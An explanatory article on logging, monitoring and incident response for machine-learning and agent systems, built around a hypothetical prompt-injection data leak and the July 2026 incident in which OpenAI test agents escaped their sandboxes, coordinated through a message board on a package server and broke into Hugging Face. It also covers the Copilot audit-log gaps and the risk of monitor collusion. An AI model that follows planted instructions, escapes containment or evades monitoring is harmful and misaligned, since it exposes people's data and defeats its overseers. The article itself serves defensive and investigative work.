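# Logging, monitoring and incident response for machine-learning systems

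## What machine-learning systems record and how incidents are handled

Logging, monitoring and incident response mean recording what happens in an organisation's computer systems, checking the records for signs of trouble, and acting on what they show. These practices are older than today's AI systems. A machine-learning system adds a model, which is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Many current systems are built around a language model, and some run it as an agent, working in a loop with tools that let it send email, query a database or execute code. When someone attacks such a system, or when an agent acts outside the limits that its operators set, responders depend on what the system recorded. The subject gained urgency in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models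 and datasets.

### Logs, transcripts, audit trails, monitoring and alerts

A log is a stored, time-stamped record of events in a system. *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an event as any observable occurrence in a computing asset, and a log as a collection of entries that each hold the information about one event. Most events are harmless, such as someone logging in or a program installing an update.

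A transcript records one run of an agent from start to finish. It contains the instructions the agent received, its reasoning if the operator keeps it, and each tool call with its result. A log, by contrast, usually covers one machine or program and mixes the activity of everyone who uses it.

An audit trail is a set of records organised so that a third party can check who or what did something, when, and with what authority. One definition in NIST's glossary entry for *audit trail* requires the record to be "sufficient to enable the reconstruction and examination of the sequence of events", and logs can fall short of this even if every entry is accurate.

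Monitoring means using rules, models or people to examine records or live activity for events that need a response. An alert is the notice that monitoring produces. It is useful to distinguish monitoring from data collection because an organisation can hold a complete log that nobody looks at. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more broadly and counts data collection as part of monitoring.

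Suppose a shop runs an agent that answers customers' emails and can look up orders in a database. One night an email arrives containing a hidden instruction, and the agent copies 4,000 customer addresses into its reply. The database log records that the agent's account read 4,000 rows at 02:14. The agent's transcript holds the email, the query and the reply, in order. An audit trail would link these records to the employee who gave the agent access to the customer table and to the date of that approval. Monitoring might be a rule that compares the size of each query with the usual size, and the alert would be the message that reaches the engineer on duty at 02:15. Without such a rule, the log entry would still exist, but the shop might first hear of the leak from a customer.

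### The layers that leave records

In that example, the email, the query and the reply each passed through a different program. A typical system has five layers that can leave records.

| Layer | What it does | Records it can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and model files | Determine how the model behaves | Changes to datasets, the origin of files, model versions |
| Model server | Runs the model on each request | Prompts, outputs, times, the version of the model |
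| Application around the model | Assembles the prompt, fetches documents, delivers the answer | User and session, documents retrieved, where the output went |
| Agent's tools | Act on other systems | Tool name, parameters, target system, human approval, result |
| Network and identity systems | Connect machines and check credentials | Logins, permission changes, replacement of keys, outgoing traffic |

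Most entries in the lower four rows appear in guidance from the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, which wrote its list for organisations that connect a language model to their own documents and business software. The list reasonably omits training data, because these organisations seldom train the model themselves. The top layer is important for organisations that do. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) describes how an attacker can tamper with training data so that the finished model performs worse or reacts to a small pattern the attacker chose. Evidence of such an attack may predate the model's first user by months, and the application's logs would not contain it.

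The layers also tend to have different owners. A company that rents a language model over the internet holds the logs of its own application, while the provider holds those of the model server. Sidhu and colleagues note that the signs of an incident can be scattered across cloud providers, partner companies and downstream developers, and that no single party sees all of them. They also include records written by people, such as documents setting out an organisation's safeguards, its approvals and the changes it made after release. An investigator needs these to find out whether an agent had permission to do what it did.

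### The stages of incident response

The standard reference for incident response in the United States is NIST's Special Publication 800-61. Its third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), separates events from incidents. Under a definition taken from US federal law, an incident is an occurrence that jeopardises, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system, or that violates or threatens to violate laws, security policies or rules of acceptable use. The response proper starts when someone decides that a suspicious event meets this definition.

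Practitioners commonly divide incident response into six stages. In the first, preparation, an organisation writes a response plan, decides who has the authority to shut a system down, makes backups and turns on logging. In the second, detection, staff analyse suspicious events found through monitoring, and someone declares an incident if the events meet criteria set in advance. In the third, containment, staff stop the incident from spreading, for instance by isolating a computer or halting a program.

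Good containment depends on scoping, or finding out which systems, credentials, data and people the incident has affected. Nelson and colleagues say that estimating an incident's magnitude is often one of the hardest parts of the job. They warn that a superficial search can let the incident continue indefinitely on machines nobody is watching.

Eradication removes what the attacker left behind, such as malicious programs and stolen keys that still work, and closes the weaknesses that let the attacker in. Recovery returns systems to normal operation, often from clean backups, and includes a check that they are clean. In the learning stage, the organisation works out what happened and changes its plans and defences accordingly.

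NIST has rearranged these stages. The previous revision, from 2012, showed them as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. According to Nelson and colleagues, this cycle suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and responders usually finished within a day or two. Incidents are now frequent, and recovery often takes weeks or months, which is too long for an organisation to wait before drawing lessons.

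Revision 3 therefore uses the six Functions of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. Govern, Identify and Protect make up preparation, which Nelson and colleagues treat as everyday risk management that supports the response. Detect, Respond and Recover make up the response, with containment and eradication both under Respond. Learning falls under Improvement, a category within Identify that takes in lessons from every other activity at any time.

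(The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) attributes the four older phases to Revision 3. NIST's text prints them as the previous model, although it leaves organisations free to use whichever model suits them.)

The new arrangement treats log generation as part of preparation and places it under Protect. Nelson and colleagues give it medium priority, which they use for activities that directly support incident response but are not central to it. They give everything under Detect, Respond and Recover high priority. These grades are defensible as a description of what responders do during an incident, but they can mislead because every later stage draws on records the organisation made earlier. Responders can add staff or buy better analysis tools during an incident, but they cannot go back and log earlier events that went unrecorded.

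### What changes when a model is involved

Much of ordinary incident response also applies to machine-learning systems. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems*, an undated guidance page, advises teams to keep using clear ownership and to keep containing incidents before investigating them, with no changes to either practice. The Isle of Man guidance notes that an AI incident can look like an ordinary stolen account or data breach. The differences are mostly in what counts as evidence and how reliably it can be reproduced.

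An attack on a machine-learning system can arrive as ordinary text. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in something the model will read, such as an email, a web page or a support ticket, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. A conventional intrusion often leaves something that security software can look for, such as a malicious program, but a prompt injection may leave only a sentence in a document. If the application did not record which documents it fetched and what they contained, the responder cannot find that sentence or stop the application from fetching it again.

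Models also give different outputs for the same input. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the server usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Microsoft notes in its guidance that engineers traditionally verify a repair by replaying the failure, but that a single clean replay proves little with a model. If a malicious email succeeds one time in twenty, one replay will miss the fault 95% of the time, and twenty independent replays will all miss it about 36% of the time (0.95 multiplied by itself twenty times). Microsoft therefore recommends monitoring the system for a period after each repair. The guidance reports no measurements, and Microsoft sells several of the monitoring products it recommends there, but the point about replay follows from how the models work. The original record is also more valuable because a responder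 may never be able to reproduce the same run.

Finally, an AI agent can cause an incident by overstepping its limits, even without an attacker. The seven example incidents that Nelson and colleagues give all involve an attacker's actions. An agent often works with credentials that its operator issued and tools that it has permission to use, in which case the identity system's log shows a valid account performing a familiar kind of action. Only the transcript is likely to show whether the agent was following its user, a stranger's hidden instruction or neither. The Japan AI Safety Institute expects that staff will often detect such cases as ordinary security incidents and trace them to the AI only on later analysis. It also warns that an organisation that cannot establish how far the problem reaches may end up suspending the whole system.

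NIST counts a violation of security policy as an incident, so its definition can cover an agent acting alone. The EU AI Act is narrower. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it reserves the term "serious incident" for cases that lead to actual harm, such as a death or the serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If an agent escapes its limits and staff stop it before it causes harm, the event could therefore be a security incident under NIST's definition but fall outside the Act's. The choice of definition affects what organisations record, because they monitor for the incidents they have defined.

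### Sparse logs

A log is sparse if it lacks events, details, links between events, or older records that an investigation needs.

The shop's agent can illustrate all of them. Events are missing if the mail server recorded the outgoing reply but nothing recorded the database query. Detail is missing if the database logged a query at 02:14 but kept neither its text nor the number of rows, so nobody can tell whether four addresses leaked or 4,000. Links are missing if five copies of the agent were running that night under one shared account, because the investigator then has records of the malicious email and the query but cannot show that the email led to the query. A session identifier that every layer copies into its own entries would solve this, and the Isle of Man guidance recommends one.

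If an organisation deletes its logs too early, investigators will have no log records for part of the incident. The retention period is how long an organisation keeps a record, and the look-back is the time between the first relevant event and the start of the investigation. If the retention period is 30 days and the look-back is 75, the logs from the first 45 days of the incident are gone, including those that would have shown how the attacker got in.

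A system can log gigabytes a day and still omit the one field that matters, and a log that is adequate for billing may be useless for an investigation. Organisations sometimes leave information out deliberately. The Isle of Man guidance suggests that those which find full prompts too sensitive to store could keep a hash instead, a short fingerprint computed from the text. An investigator who already has the exact text of a suspect prompt can check whether its hash matches one in the log, but hashes do not help anyone discover an attack whose wording they do not know.

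The complaint that machine-learning systems give incident responders too little information is several years old. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), a Microsoft team's study, reports interviews with model developers and security staff at 28 organisations. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems (the paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28). The paper describes these systems as "illegible" to security analysts and does not settle whether responders should collect the model file, the queries, the training data or all of them after an attack. It recommends that developers log high-impact activities, check that known attacks leave traceable events, and send those events to the tools that security teams already use. The sample excluded start-ups and leaned towards security-sensitive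 organisations, mostly in the United States and Europe. The study considered only malicious attackers, so it did not cover agents that exceed their limits unprompted.

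## What a log must contain to reconstruct an event

An investigator can reconstruct an event from a log that shows what went into the model, what came out, what the agent then did and whose authority it used.

### A complete record of one session

Suppose the shop also runs a customer service chat agent. The agent can search help documents, some of which suppliers write, and look up orders in the customer database. The shop intends it to look up only the customer it is talking to. A customer asks how to return a lamp. The agent's search finds a returns guide in which someone has hidden an instruction to fetch the details of every customer with an open return and paste them into a support ticket that a supplier can read. The agent does this, then answers the customer's question correctly.

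| Time | Recorded by | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Chat application | Customer 88213 asks how to return a damaged lamp |
| 10:02:12 | Document search | Passage 3 of the returns guide, version 7, enters the prompt; hash of the passage |
| 10:02:13 | Model server | Model version, system prompt version 31, temperature 0.7; output: a request to find all customers with open returns |
| 10:02:14 | Customer database | Account "support-agent", key 5520; text of the query; 312 rows returned, with names, addresses and phone numbers |
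| 10:02:16 | Model server | Same versions and settings; output: a request to write the 312 rows to a ticket |
| 10:02:17 | Ticket system | Account "support-agent", key 5520; 312 rows written; list of people who can read the ticket |
| 10:02:19 | Chat application | Text of the reply to customer 88213 |

The system prompt contains the shop's standing instructions to the model, and temperature sets how random the model's word choice is. Each of the seven entries also has the same session identifier, S-4471.

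### Removing one field at a time

The agent fetched 312 people's details during a chat with customer 88213. Without the customer's message in the log, the investigator cannot tell whether the customer, who would be the obvious suspect, asked for the data.

If the document entry is missing, the investigator can see that the agent misbehaved but not where the instruction came from. Knowing that the agent had access to the library helps little if the library holds thousands of documents. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends recording which passages entered the model's context window (the text it works from at a given step), not just what it could have searched. The log also needs the version number, because whoever planted the instruction may since have replaced version 7 with a clean version 8. The hash helps only if the shop also kept a copy of version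 7.

Some agents also keep a memory between sessions. A hidden instruction could enter that memory on Monday and take effect on Thursday, even if the agent retrieves no suspicious document that day. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for agents, recommends recording changes to memory for this reason, as well as the origin of any outside data.

If the log omits the model and prompt versions, the investigator cannot tell which other sessions ran under the same conditions. If the shop changed its system prompt on Tuesday and the leak happened on Wednesday, the change might be the cause, and the investigator would need to check every session since Tuesday. The temperature setting is less important. An engineer testing a repair would want it because it affects how often the same document would produce the same failure, but the shop doesn't need it to establish whose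 data leaked.

A log should keep both the model's output and the tool's action, even though they look like duplicates and dropping one would save storage. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes a format for agent logs that records the action the model proposed separately from the command that ran. In the example, the database entry shows only that 312 rows came back. The model's output may have specified all of them, or it may have specified one customer and a fault in the tool's code may have returned the rest, which would need a different repair. Without the text of the final reply, the shop also cannot rule out that customer 88213 saw other people's addresses.

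The shop needs the results of the tool calls to determine whom it has to inform. If the row count and columns are missing from the log, the shop may have to assume that the agent read the whole table. If the ticket entry is missing, the incident looks like an improper internal lookup, even though the data reached an outside company.

Finally, removing the session identifier leaves seven accurate entries with nothing to connect them. An investigator could try to match them by time, but on a busy morning forty chats might be active in the same few seconds. Clocks on different machines also differ. If the database's clock runs three seconds slow, the lookup appears at 10:02:11, before the agent retrieved the guide, so the guide seems not to have caused it. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) argues for connecting the request, retrieved data, tool calls, human approval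 and final action in a single recoverable chain. It notes that vehicle cybersecurity rules already require such traceability for car software, while agents in power systems, robotics and communication networks have no equivalent rule.

### Credentials and attribution

In the complete log, key 5520 belongs to one copy of the agent. If all forty copies and an engineer's reporting script shared that key, the database would record a valid login by "support-agent" whichever program ran the query. Investigators would have to guess from the timing which program was responsible, and the engineer could not prove that it wasn't the script. Programs do share keys in practice, as OpenAI's agents did in the July 2026 intrusion.

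The session identifier only partly makes up for a shared key. The database rejects a wrong key, but it stores whatever session identifier the application attaches to a request. Someone who has stolen the shared key can therefore attach any identifier to a query, including one from an unrelated chat. A separate key for each copy of the agent would narrow the search for the source of a theft to the places where that key was stored, though it would not prevent the theft.

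Events are harder to reconstruct when agents delegate work to other agents. If the chat agent asks a second agent to search the database, the database's log entry names only the second agent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that each delegated task record the verified identity of the calling agent, the permissions that came with the request, the outcome, and identifiers for the whole workflow and the parent task. An investigator can then follow the parent tasks back to the original chat. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) suggests linking each tool call to the agent's plan at that moment and to the token that authorised the call, so that an investigator could list every call that used a given token after the plan changed.

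For a human approval, *Agent Flight Recorder* calls for logging the approver's identity, the time and the exact prompt the approver saw. It also recommends a cryptographic signature that ties the approval to one action. If an employee had clicked "approve" on a message that read "look up return", a log that recorded only the approval would make it seem that the employee had agreed to export 312 customers' details.

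### Why rerunning the model cannot replace the record

An investigator with an incomplete log might try to fill the gap by giving the agent the same question again. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recording tool for agents, calls this a new experiment, not a reproduction. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists what a replay may depend on: the model version, preprocessing, inference settings, random seed, the state of the document store and of the tools, the routing of requests between models, and any provider updates. A company that rents its model controls only some of these. The provider may have changed or retired the model since the incident, sometimes without telling anyone.

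Suppose the shop restores version 7 of the guide and runs the chat ten times, using a copy of the database so that nothing leaks again. In three of the runs, the agent fetches all the open returns. These runs show that the guide can cause the failure, and engineers can repeat them to test a repair. They do not show whether the guide caused the failure at 10:02 that morning, how many rows the agent read then, or who received them.

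### What sampling does to a reconstruction

Full records of every prompt and tool call take up a lot of storage, so operators sometimes keep only a random fraction of them. This can work well for measuring average response times, but it is a poor basis for reconstructing a sequence of events.

Suppose an incident consists of k steps and the system logs each step independently with probability p. The system logs at least one step with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k and every step with probability p^k. For p = 0.1 and k = 20, these probabilities are about 88% and 10^−20. An operator could therefore have traces of nearly nine in ten such incidents in its logs and still never be able to reconstruct one.

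Raising the rate to p = 0.9 still gives only about a 12% chance of a complete record of 20 steps. To get a complete record 95% of the time, the system would need to log each step with a probability of about 99.7%. An investigator can often manage without a complete record, but some pairs of entries are essential. In the shop's case, the investigator needs both the document entry and the database entry to blame the guide, and at p = 0.1 the chance of having both is 1%.

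These figures assume that the system decides separately whether to log each step. Many systems can instead decide once per session whether to keep everything or nothing. With p = 0.1, a session then has a 10% chance of being recorded in full and otherwise leaves no record. For a single incident, the operator loses a good chance of noticing something but gains a modest chance of understanding it. If the same attack hits 20 sessions, the chance that at least one is recorded in full is again about 88%, which may be enough to explain how the attack works. The operator would still have records of only two affected sessions on average, and could not identify the other victims.

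Independence can also fail in ways that make an event harder to reconstruct. An overloaded logging system tends to drop entries in bursts, and an agent that suddenly makes thousands of calls may itself cause the overload. A system may also omit a whole category of event, such as document retrieval. Those steps are then never recorded, so sampling the other steps at a higher rate cannot produce a complete record.

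### How much machine-learning software logs

The best evidence on ordinary practice comes from *Studying Logging Practice in Machine Learning-based Applications* (2023), in which Foalem, Khomh and Li examined the source code of 110 public projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. They excluded projects with fewer than 100 recorded changes to avoid tutorials and class assignments. They then counted logging statements, the lines of code that write an entry to a log.

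Of the 110 projects, 86 (78%) contained at least one such statement. On average there was one per 290 lines of code, compared with one per 30 in earlier research on C and C++ programs and one per 51 in Java programs. (The abstract says that logging is also rarer than in Android apps, but the paper's figure for Android is one per 479 lines, which would make logging less common there.) The team reports classifying a sample of about 2,000 statements. About 36% belonged to model training and under 4% to deployment, the stage when an incident involving users would occur.

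That gap is striking but needs careful interpretation. As Foalem and colleagues note, training accounts for a larger share of the code. The number of logging statements is also a poor measure of the volume of records, since one statement on a busy server can write millions of entries. The projects were open-source, and commercial systems may log more. The projects were also built around older libraries, and the study did not cover agents.

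*Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examined what logging statements record, using a sample of 340 from 85 projects that showed some concern for principles such as privacy and fairness. It found that 73% recorded no metric, 14% recorded training settings and 5% recorded the model's performance. The study was looking for material that could support audits of fairness or privacy. Statements without metrics may still help an incident responder, for whom a message that a connection failed at 10:02 could be more useful than an accuracy score. The accompanying survey drew only 22 responses, a response rate of 0.8%.

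The group has since planned a larger study. *Empirical Characterization of Logging Smells in Machine Learning Code* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2026) sets out a protocol for finding recurring bad practices among 86,143 logging statements in 444 active projects, but reports no results yet.

Tools for recording agents have since multiplied. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) lists many that trace an agent's steps, including Langfuse, AgentOps and Arize Phoenix. But developers may not use them, or may not switch on the fields an investigator needs. In the 2023 study, developers used general-purpose logging tools 11 times as often as specialised machine-learning ones, even though the specialised tools were already available.

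### Proposals for audit trails

The session log shows what the agent did, but not whether anyone had allowed it to. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes recording human decisions in the same trail as technical events. The three types of decision entry are approvals, waivers of a normal control, and attestations, which are formal statements about matters such as licensing or completed tests. Each entry records the person responsible, the reason, the systems it covers and any conditions.

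All entries share certain fields, including the time, the actor, the type of event, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. Each entry also contains a hash of the previous one, which makes later changes detectable. Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source library to show that developers can add this kind of log to existing training and server code with few changes. In one of their two invented examples, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The bank could use the log to look up which model version, prompt template and settings were live at the time and who had approved them, instead of searching through emails and configuration files.

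For the shop, such a trail might show that the head of customer service had approved database access for looking up one customer at a time. But the key allowed the agent to read the whole table. This mismatch is arguably the most important fact about the incident, and none of the seven session entries contains it. Those entries would still be needed, because the trail's shared fields do not include a session or a credential, and by default the library records hashes of requests and responses, leaving the full text to separate logs with tighter access.

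Proposals for agents cover that finer level but disagree about whether to keep the model's reasoning, the text some models produce while working towards an answer. *Agent Flight Recorder* deliberately leaves it out. *AgentTrace* (2026) includes a "cognitive" trace alongside its operational and contextual ones. In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, the agent writes its own account of its reasoning and actions, separate programs record the actual commands and file changes, and another program scores how well the account matches the records. This seems the soundest of the three approaches, because reasoning text can help an investigator see why an agent followed a hidden instruction, but it is model output and may not match what the agent did.

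*AgentTrace* describes itself as the first open standard for structured agent logging, yet several incompatible formats appeared in the same year. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but according to *Beyond Predictable Paths*, existing provisions do not specify fields for tool calls, memory changes or delegation. A company could therefore comply and still lack the entries the shop's investigator would need.

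### Which evidence to collect first

If the log is incomplete when an incident is discovered, responders have to collect the remaining evidence before it disappears. Investigators of ordinary computers follow an order of volatility, collecting the shortest-lived evidence first, so they copy memory before the disk and the disk before the archive. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a nine-level version for AI systems.

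| Order | Evidence | What becomes of it in the shop's case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Memory of the chips running the model | Later requests overwrite it, possibly within seconds |
| 2 | The full text in the context window | It usually vanishes with the request unless the application logged it |
| 3 | Network traffic and tool calls in transit | Only a capture already running would hold them |
| 4 | Memory of the server and the agent software | A restart erases it |
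| 5 | Logs of requests and responses | They survive if logging was on |
| 6 | The document store | It changes when a supplier edits the guide |
| 7 | Saved agent transcripts and memory | They survive if the agent software saves them |
| 8 | Model files | They are stable, but the provider holds them |
| 9 | Training data and its history | They are stable, but the provider holds them |

Most of the evidence at the top of the list cannot be recovered by the time anyone investigates. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe recovering the chips' memory as largely aspirational with current tools, and the context window and network traffic survive only if someone set up recording in advance. The evidence at the bottom of the list lasts, but an organisation that rents its model cannot get it without the provider's help, so the party harmed first is often the least able to explain the harm.

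Outside investigators usually cannot check that the model they are testing is the one that caused the harm. One proposal is model version attestation, a verifiable, time-stamped link between an output and the exact model, settings and retrieved material that produced it.

A position paper proposed this order, and according to the paper, nobody has yet evaluated the accompanying workflow on a body of real investigations. Responders should treat the order as a default. In the shop's case, the document store ranks below the request logs, but an employee who finds the hidden instruction might delete the guide within minutes, while the logs might last for weeks. Responders should then save the guide first.

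### The Microsoft 365 Copilot audit gap

One of these fields can go missing without anyone noticing, as happened with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an organisation's own files. When Copilot reads a file for someone, the audit log should record the access. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, was testing a product that relied on the log when he found that Copilot sometimes returned information from a file without the expected record. His account, Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, says the gap could arise by accident as well as on purpose.

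Korman reported the flaw to Microsoft immediately. By 10 July, Copilot's behaviour had changed, although Microsoft's case tracker still said the company was reproducing the problem. On 2 August, Microsoft told him that a full fix would arrive on 17 August and that he could publish from 18 August. Petri's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaw Allowing Audit Log Evasion* also dates the fix to 17 August, but it draws on Korman's account. Microsoft rated the flaw "important", one level below "critical", and did not assign it a CVE number, the public identifier that security teams use to track vulnerabilities. In a call on 14 August, Microsoft told Korman that it had no plans to disclose the flaw. heise online's *AI assistant* also reports that Microsoft informed neither customers nor the public, and that it had known of the flaw for months. According to Korman, another researcher, Michael Bargury,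 had disclosed it a year earlier.

Microsoft said it withheld a CVE number because the fix would reach customers automatically, so they did not need to install anything. That is reasonable for future records, but the fix could not restore entries that Copilot had never written. Customers still needed to stop treating a missing entry as evidence that nobody had read a file. An organisation investigating a departing employee might have cleared that person because of an incomplete log. Other records would not necessarily have filled the gap. Korman could no longer produce a screenshot of an accidental case because Copilot appeared to have shortened his chat history.

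Nobody has shown that the flaw led to a loss of data. The OECD's AI incident database entry, *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), describes no specific harm. This is weak reassurance, because the missing log entries would have revealed any improper access.

Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports a separate gap in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. From at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, the product failed to log certain administrative actions, including changes to how agents were shared and how their users logged in. Microsoft fixed this by 5 October, but logging for two of the four affected event types later became unreliable again and was still unreliable in March 2026. Customers can catch such failures by performing a known action and checking that the expected log entry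 appears, then repeating the test after the vendor updates the product.

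## From records to alerts, and from alerts to action

A record helps to stop an incident only if someone notices it, understands it and acts on it. Investigators can easily overlook that these are separate steps, because by then they already know which entries matter. In the shop's case, the database log records that the chat agent read 312 customers' details at 10:02:14. A monitoring rule might pick out that entry from thousands of harmless ones. An engineer would then have to work out that the agent was following a hidden instruction rather than compiling a routine list of returns. Finally, someone with authority would have to revoke the agent's key and close the ticket that the supplier can read.

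The probability of a response is the product of four terms:

P(response) = P(recorded) × P(noticed, if recorded) × P(understood, if noticed) × P(acted on, if understood)

Suppose an organisation records 95% of harmful events, and its staff notice half of those, understand 80% of what they notice and act on 70% of what they understand. It then acts on about 27% of harmful events. Perfect logging would raise this only to 28%, while noticing three-quarters of the recorded events would raise it to 40%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the four rates as independent. In practice, better records can also improve the later steps. For example, an engineer who receives the customer's question along with the alert has less to guess. The calculation also leaves out incidents that people learn of without any log, for instance because a server stops working or an outsider calls.

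### Rules, anomaly detection and model-based review

The simplest way to detect a problem is with a rule that raises an alert when a fixed condition holds. For example, the shop could write a rule that flags any chat session that reads more than one customer's record. Rules are easy to run and explain, but someone has to foresee the problem. The shop's rule would miss an agent that read the right customer's record and sent it to the wrong person.

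Anomaly detection compares activity with what is usual. If the chat agent's lookups normally return between one and six rows, a lookup that returns 312 is far outside the range, and nobody has to choose a limit in advance. The comparison depends on knowing whose activity it is. If a nightly reporting script uses the same key and reads thousands of rows, 312 rows looks ordinary for that key. Misbehaviour that grows slowly can also escape notice, because it becomes part of the baseline.

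In model-based review, a second language model reads the agent's transcript and judges whether the agent stayed within its task. It could detect that a customer asked about a lamp and the agent then fetched everyone's details, which the other two methods would show less directly. When the reviewer also reads the agent's written reasoning, developers call this chain-of-thought monitoring. OpenAI used its GPT-5.4 Thinking model to build such a reviewer for its internal coding agents. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the reviewer examines tool use and reasoning within 30 minutes of the end of an interaction, assigns a category and severity, and sends suspicious cases to people. That delay is short for a five-minute task, but if an agent works for days, a review that begins at the end could come long after the harm.

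### The base-rate problem

Harmful sessions are usually rare, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose a company's agents run a million sessions a day, of which 20 are harmful. A detector catches 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 18 harmful sessions and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 1.8% of its alerts are genuine.

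If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the company needs about 170 hours of checking a day, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts. Each person would check about 48 alerts and, on average, find less than one real incident. They would soon have good reason to expect the next alert to be false, and might dismiss a real one too quickly.

Making the detector more sensitive barely helps, since catching all 20 harmful sessions adds only two genuine alerts. Reducing the false alert rate to 0.01% helps much more. It leaves about 100 false alerts, so 15% of all alerts are genuine.

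A second detector can achieve a larger reduction if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. The figures in the table are for two detectors, each assumed to be as accurate as the original.

| Arrangement | Harmful sessions caught, of 20 | False alerts a day | Genuine share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 18 | 1,000 | 1.8% |
| Two, alert if either flags a session | 19.8 | 2,000 | 1% |
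| Two, alert only if both flag a session | 16.2 | 1 | 94% |
| The same, but the second repeats half of the first's false alerts | 16.2 | 500 | 3% |

Requiring both detectors to agree misses about two more harmful sessions a day, but one person could check the resulting list in a morning. The last row of the table shows how much this depends on the detectors being independent. An employee's legitimate export of customer data might trigger both a size rule and an anomaly detector, because both use the number of rows exported. A better pair would use different evidence, such as the row count from the database and a model's assessment of the chat. The company can combine these only if it knows they belong to the same session, so false alerts are harder to filter out when the log has no session identifiers.

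In a discussion of *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a member of the monitoring team wrote that several monitors, including older models, check every run. The team member also acknowledged a need to watch for collusion, in which a monitoring model covers for the agent it is checking. Using different models should reduce that risk. But language models often learn from similar data and may overlook the same things, so their errors are probably correlated.

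The base rate also varies with the setting. A million customer chats may contain 20 harmful ones, whereas agents taking a hacking test may misbehave far more often. In those tests, analysts have trouble telling misbehaviour from permitted behaviour, which already looks like an attack.

### The Hugging Face incident in outline

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit flaws in software. It ran the models as agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without direct internet access, and left off the safety filters used in its public products. The agents could reach Artifactory, a server that OpenAI hosted for installing software packages. They used it as a message board and, from 8 July, exploited flaws in it to reach the internet, where they looked for solutions to their tasks. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, they broke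 into Hugging Face's systems by combining exposed credentials with flaws in those systems. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets in Hugging Face's production systems, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model did most of this, with some involvement from GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial OpenAI model. According to *Brief independent investigation* (Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced its own role on 21 July.

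### The warning signs, April to July

The earliest sign in OpenAI's timeline is a file that an agent wrote to Artifactory at 07:59 UTC on 20 April. OpenAI can date the file to the minute, so some record of it survived, but OpenAI mentions no alert. The failure here was in reading the record, although one stray file is weak evidence of a problem. Agents had access to Artifactory to install packages, so a rule that flagged their uploads might have caught this with few false alerts.

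On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents discovered such notes the next day, and the notes grew into a message board. OpenAI had given the agents shared credentials that allowed this, so they did not need to exploit a flaw, and a monitor looking only for break-ins would have found nothing. Again the evidence was recorded but missed, since the notes were in plain text and the first agent had mentioned in its reasoning the idea of communicating by uploading one. But because the agents shared credentials, Artifactory's login data alone would not have shown which agent wrote which note.

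By 26 May, agents were reaching the internet through server-side request forgery (tricking a server into sending requests on someone else's behalf). Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access, the two behaviours that would matter most in July. Yet about 40 days later, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the board, which was a failure of escalation. OpenAI does not say what the team thought of its discovery or whom it told.

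The next sign came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many machines to find which will accept a connection. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route through the network. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlights this decision, which is the clearest case of activity being recorded and noticed but not acted on.

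The decision may have been easier to defend at the time than it looks now. ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so a port sweep could have looked like part of the test. But the responders also knew that supposedly isolated agents were communicating, which the test did not call for. They also appear to have missed a more serious breach the previous evening, when agents obtained an administrator's token for Artifactory and created two administrator accounts. OpenAI reports finding evidence of an unauthorised account only on 5 July. Stopping the run on 27 June would have cut it off two days before agents were first confirmed to have used that access to run programs on the server, and two weeks before they first extracted credentials from Hugging Face. It might not have prevented the attack, since other runs had access to the same server.

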